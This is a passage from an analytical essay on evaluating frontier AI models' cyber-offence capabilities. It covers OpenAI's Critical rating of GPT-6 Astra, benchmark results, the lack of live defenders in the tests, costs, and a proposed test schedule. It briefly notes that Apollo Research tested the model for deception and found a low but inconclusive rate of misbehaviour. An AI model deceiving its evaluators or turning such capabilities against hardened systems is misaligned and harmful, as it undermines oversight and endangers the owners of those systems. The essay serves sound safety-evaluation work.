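The ceiling should therefore decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the defended result should influence how strict they are and whom they apply to. Too much restriction is easier to undo than too little, because a company can lift a needless restriction in a day but a hospital can't take back stolen records. In the invented example, 2 successes in 10 would be a fair reason to give verified security teams earlier access to the model's full abilities while keeping the filters on for everyone else. For a model with downloadable weights, I would not relax the safeguards because of the defended result, since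 the developer couldn't tighten them later if that result turned out to be wrong.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

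A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. A hardened target is one whose owner has closed off as many weaknesses as possible. Neither condition requires anyone to be watching the target.

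On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it applied stricter controls before it had finished testing. It delayed parts of the model's development and release. It restarted a large paused training run on 28 August, announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

| Test in the system card | What the model received | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
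|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known weaknesses in a browser component, with the repairs | Full score |
| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | Weaknesses disclosed after the model's training data ended | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol; also found two unknown weaknesses |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 isolated targets with source code | 10 solved, against 1 for Sol |
| Expert-supervised browser test | Source code, builds, standard tools and web access | Full attack after 29 hours; 12 more for the official release |
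| Expert-supervised operating-system test | The same kind of help | Full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Real software and hardware, no planted weaknesses | 86 of 226 solved, against 34 for Sol; none of the seven hardest |

No live defenders took part in any of these tests, and the system card treats all the scores as lower bounds. In effect, OpenAI rated the model on what it can do unopposed. The lack of defenders matters less here because the evidence mainly concerns the condition about finding weaknesses in software, and defenders can't stop a model from studying source code in a laboratory. They do matter for the other condition, carrying out attacks from start to finish, so a rating that relied on it would need something like an adversarial stage.

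The evidence for "many" hardened systems is weaker than the evidence that the model is very capable. OpenAI's expert-supervised tests covered only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI also thinks Astra's knowledge of old weaknesses may have inflated its ExploitBench score. Still, when a company is unsure, it is safer to rate the model too high than too low.

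OpenAI's framework lets the company take its own safeguards into account when it judges how likely severe harm is. A filter that blocks hacking requests can therefore justify a release, as it did for Astra.

The critic of the 2025 framework thought the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high" and the High threshold vague. OpenAI rated a model Critical within seventeen months of publishing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework in August, so the definitions may change.

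### How Anthropic's threshold treats defenders

In the Frontier Model Forum's table, Anthropic's threshold covers models that can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, including "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". It does not require that the targets be hardened, but it is the only threshold in the table that mentions how easily defenders would detect an intruder.

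A test without live defenders can't show that an intrusion is hard to detect unless someone saves and reads the alerts. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also had no live defenders, although Anthropic's wording gives more reason to include them than OpenAI's does.

Testers could cheaply gather some of the missing evidence by using detect-only monitoring and telling the agent in some runs that defenders are watching. Testing whether a real team could act on the alerts would still require live defenders.

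### Cost and time

For major programmes, Pentagon testers brief DOT&E on the test concept at least 180 days before operational testing and submit the detailed plan at least 60 days before. AI evaluators rarely get that much time. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Some outside testers get much less. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to Gooding, and said the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence either way, partly because of the short window.

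A plan written for one model would also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 1 December, 89 days later, AISI had published results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about half of the Pentagon's longer deadline.

However, most of the preparation doesn't need the new model. The evaluator can build the range, write the rules for white cards, choose the defenders and agree on the service level months ahead, using an older model to find the faults. The 180-day plan is then for a type of test, and the evaluator needs the new model only for the runs.

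The table gives a rough estimate for those runs, assuming a 36-hour limit per run, ten copies of the range, and an attacker that costs as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The analysts' wage is invented.

| Runs | Time with the model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 undefended | 36 hours, all at once | $1,680 |
| 10 against AI defenders | 36 hours, all at once | $1,680, plus the defenders' model usage |
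| 2 against one human team | 72 hours, one after the other | $28,800 for five analysts on duty at $80 an hour, plus $336 |

Two human-defended runs cost about seventeen times as much as ten undefended ones. The defended runs also need nine eight-hour shifts for each of the five seats, and the analysts must be available the week the model arrives. Building the range costs far more than any of this, but the evaluator can reuse it until the models solve it. The table leaves out the people needed to monitor runs with filters off.

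### A proposal for when time is short

The following is a proposal, not an established practice. It assumes that the evaluator has prepared everything that doesn't need the model.

| Time with the model | What to run | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 undefended runs with full information, and detect-only monitoring throughout | The measured ceiling, and a replay estimate for several response delays |
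| 10 days | The same, plus 10 runs with the same information against a frozen AI defender | Two rates that differ only in the defenders |
| 30 days | All of these, plus 10 undefended runs without information, 10 more against the AI defender, and 2 against a human team | The effect of information, a narrower defended rate, and a check on whether people respond differently |

The undefended runs come first because their result determines how the evaluator should use the remaining time. If the agent fails all ten, the evaluator should spend that time on better tools, a larger budget and hints from a person, and leave the defenders out. If the agent succeeds every time, extra runs are most useful against defenders, where the interval is wider. In the invented example, going from 2 successes in 10 defended runs to 4 in 20 would narrow the interval from 3–56% to 6–44%.

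The evaluator should depart from this order when the model's predecessor has already solved the range in every run. Three undefended runs are then enough to check that the range and the agent's software work, and most of a three-day window can go to runs against the AI defender. Three successes alone would be weak evidence of a high ceiling, but the newer model is unlikely to have lost its predecessor's ability. If one of the three runs fails, the evaluator should find out why before continuing.

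If time runs out, evaluators should drop the human team first and the alert logs last. Recording alerts adds almost no time to a run, and a different analyst can review them after the developer has withdrawn access to the model. A three-day report should label its replay estimate as a calculation and keep it in a separate column from any measured defended rate, because in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* the simplest version of the calculation matched the outcome in only one of four cases.
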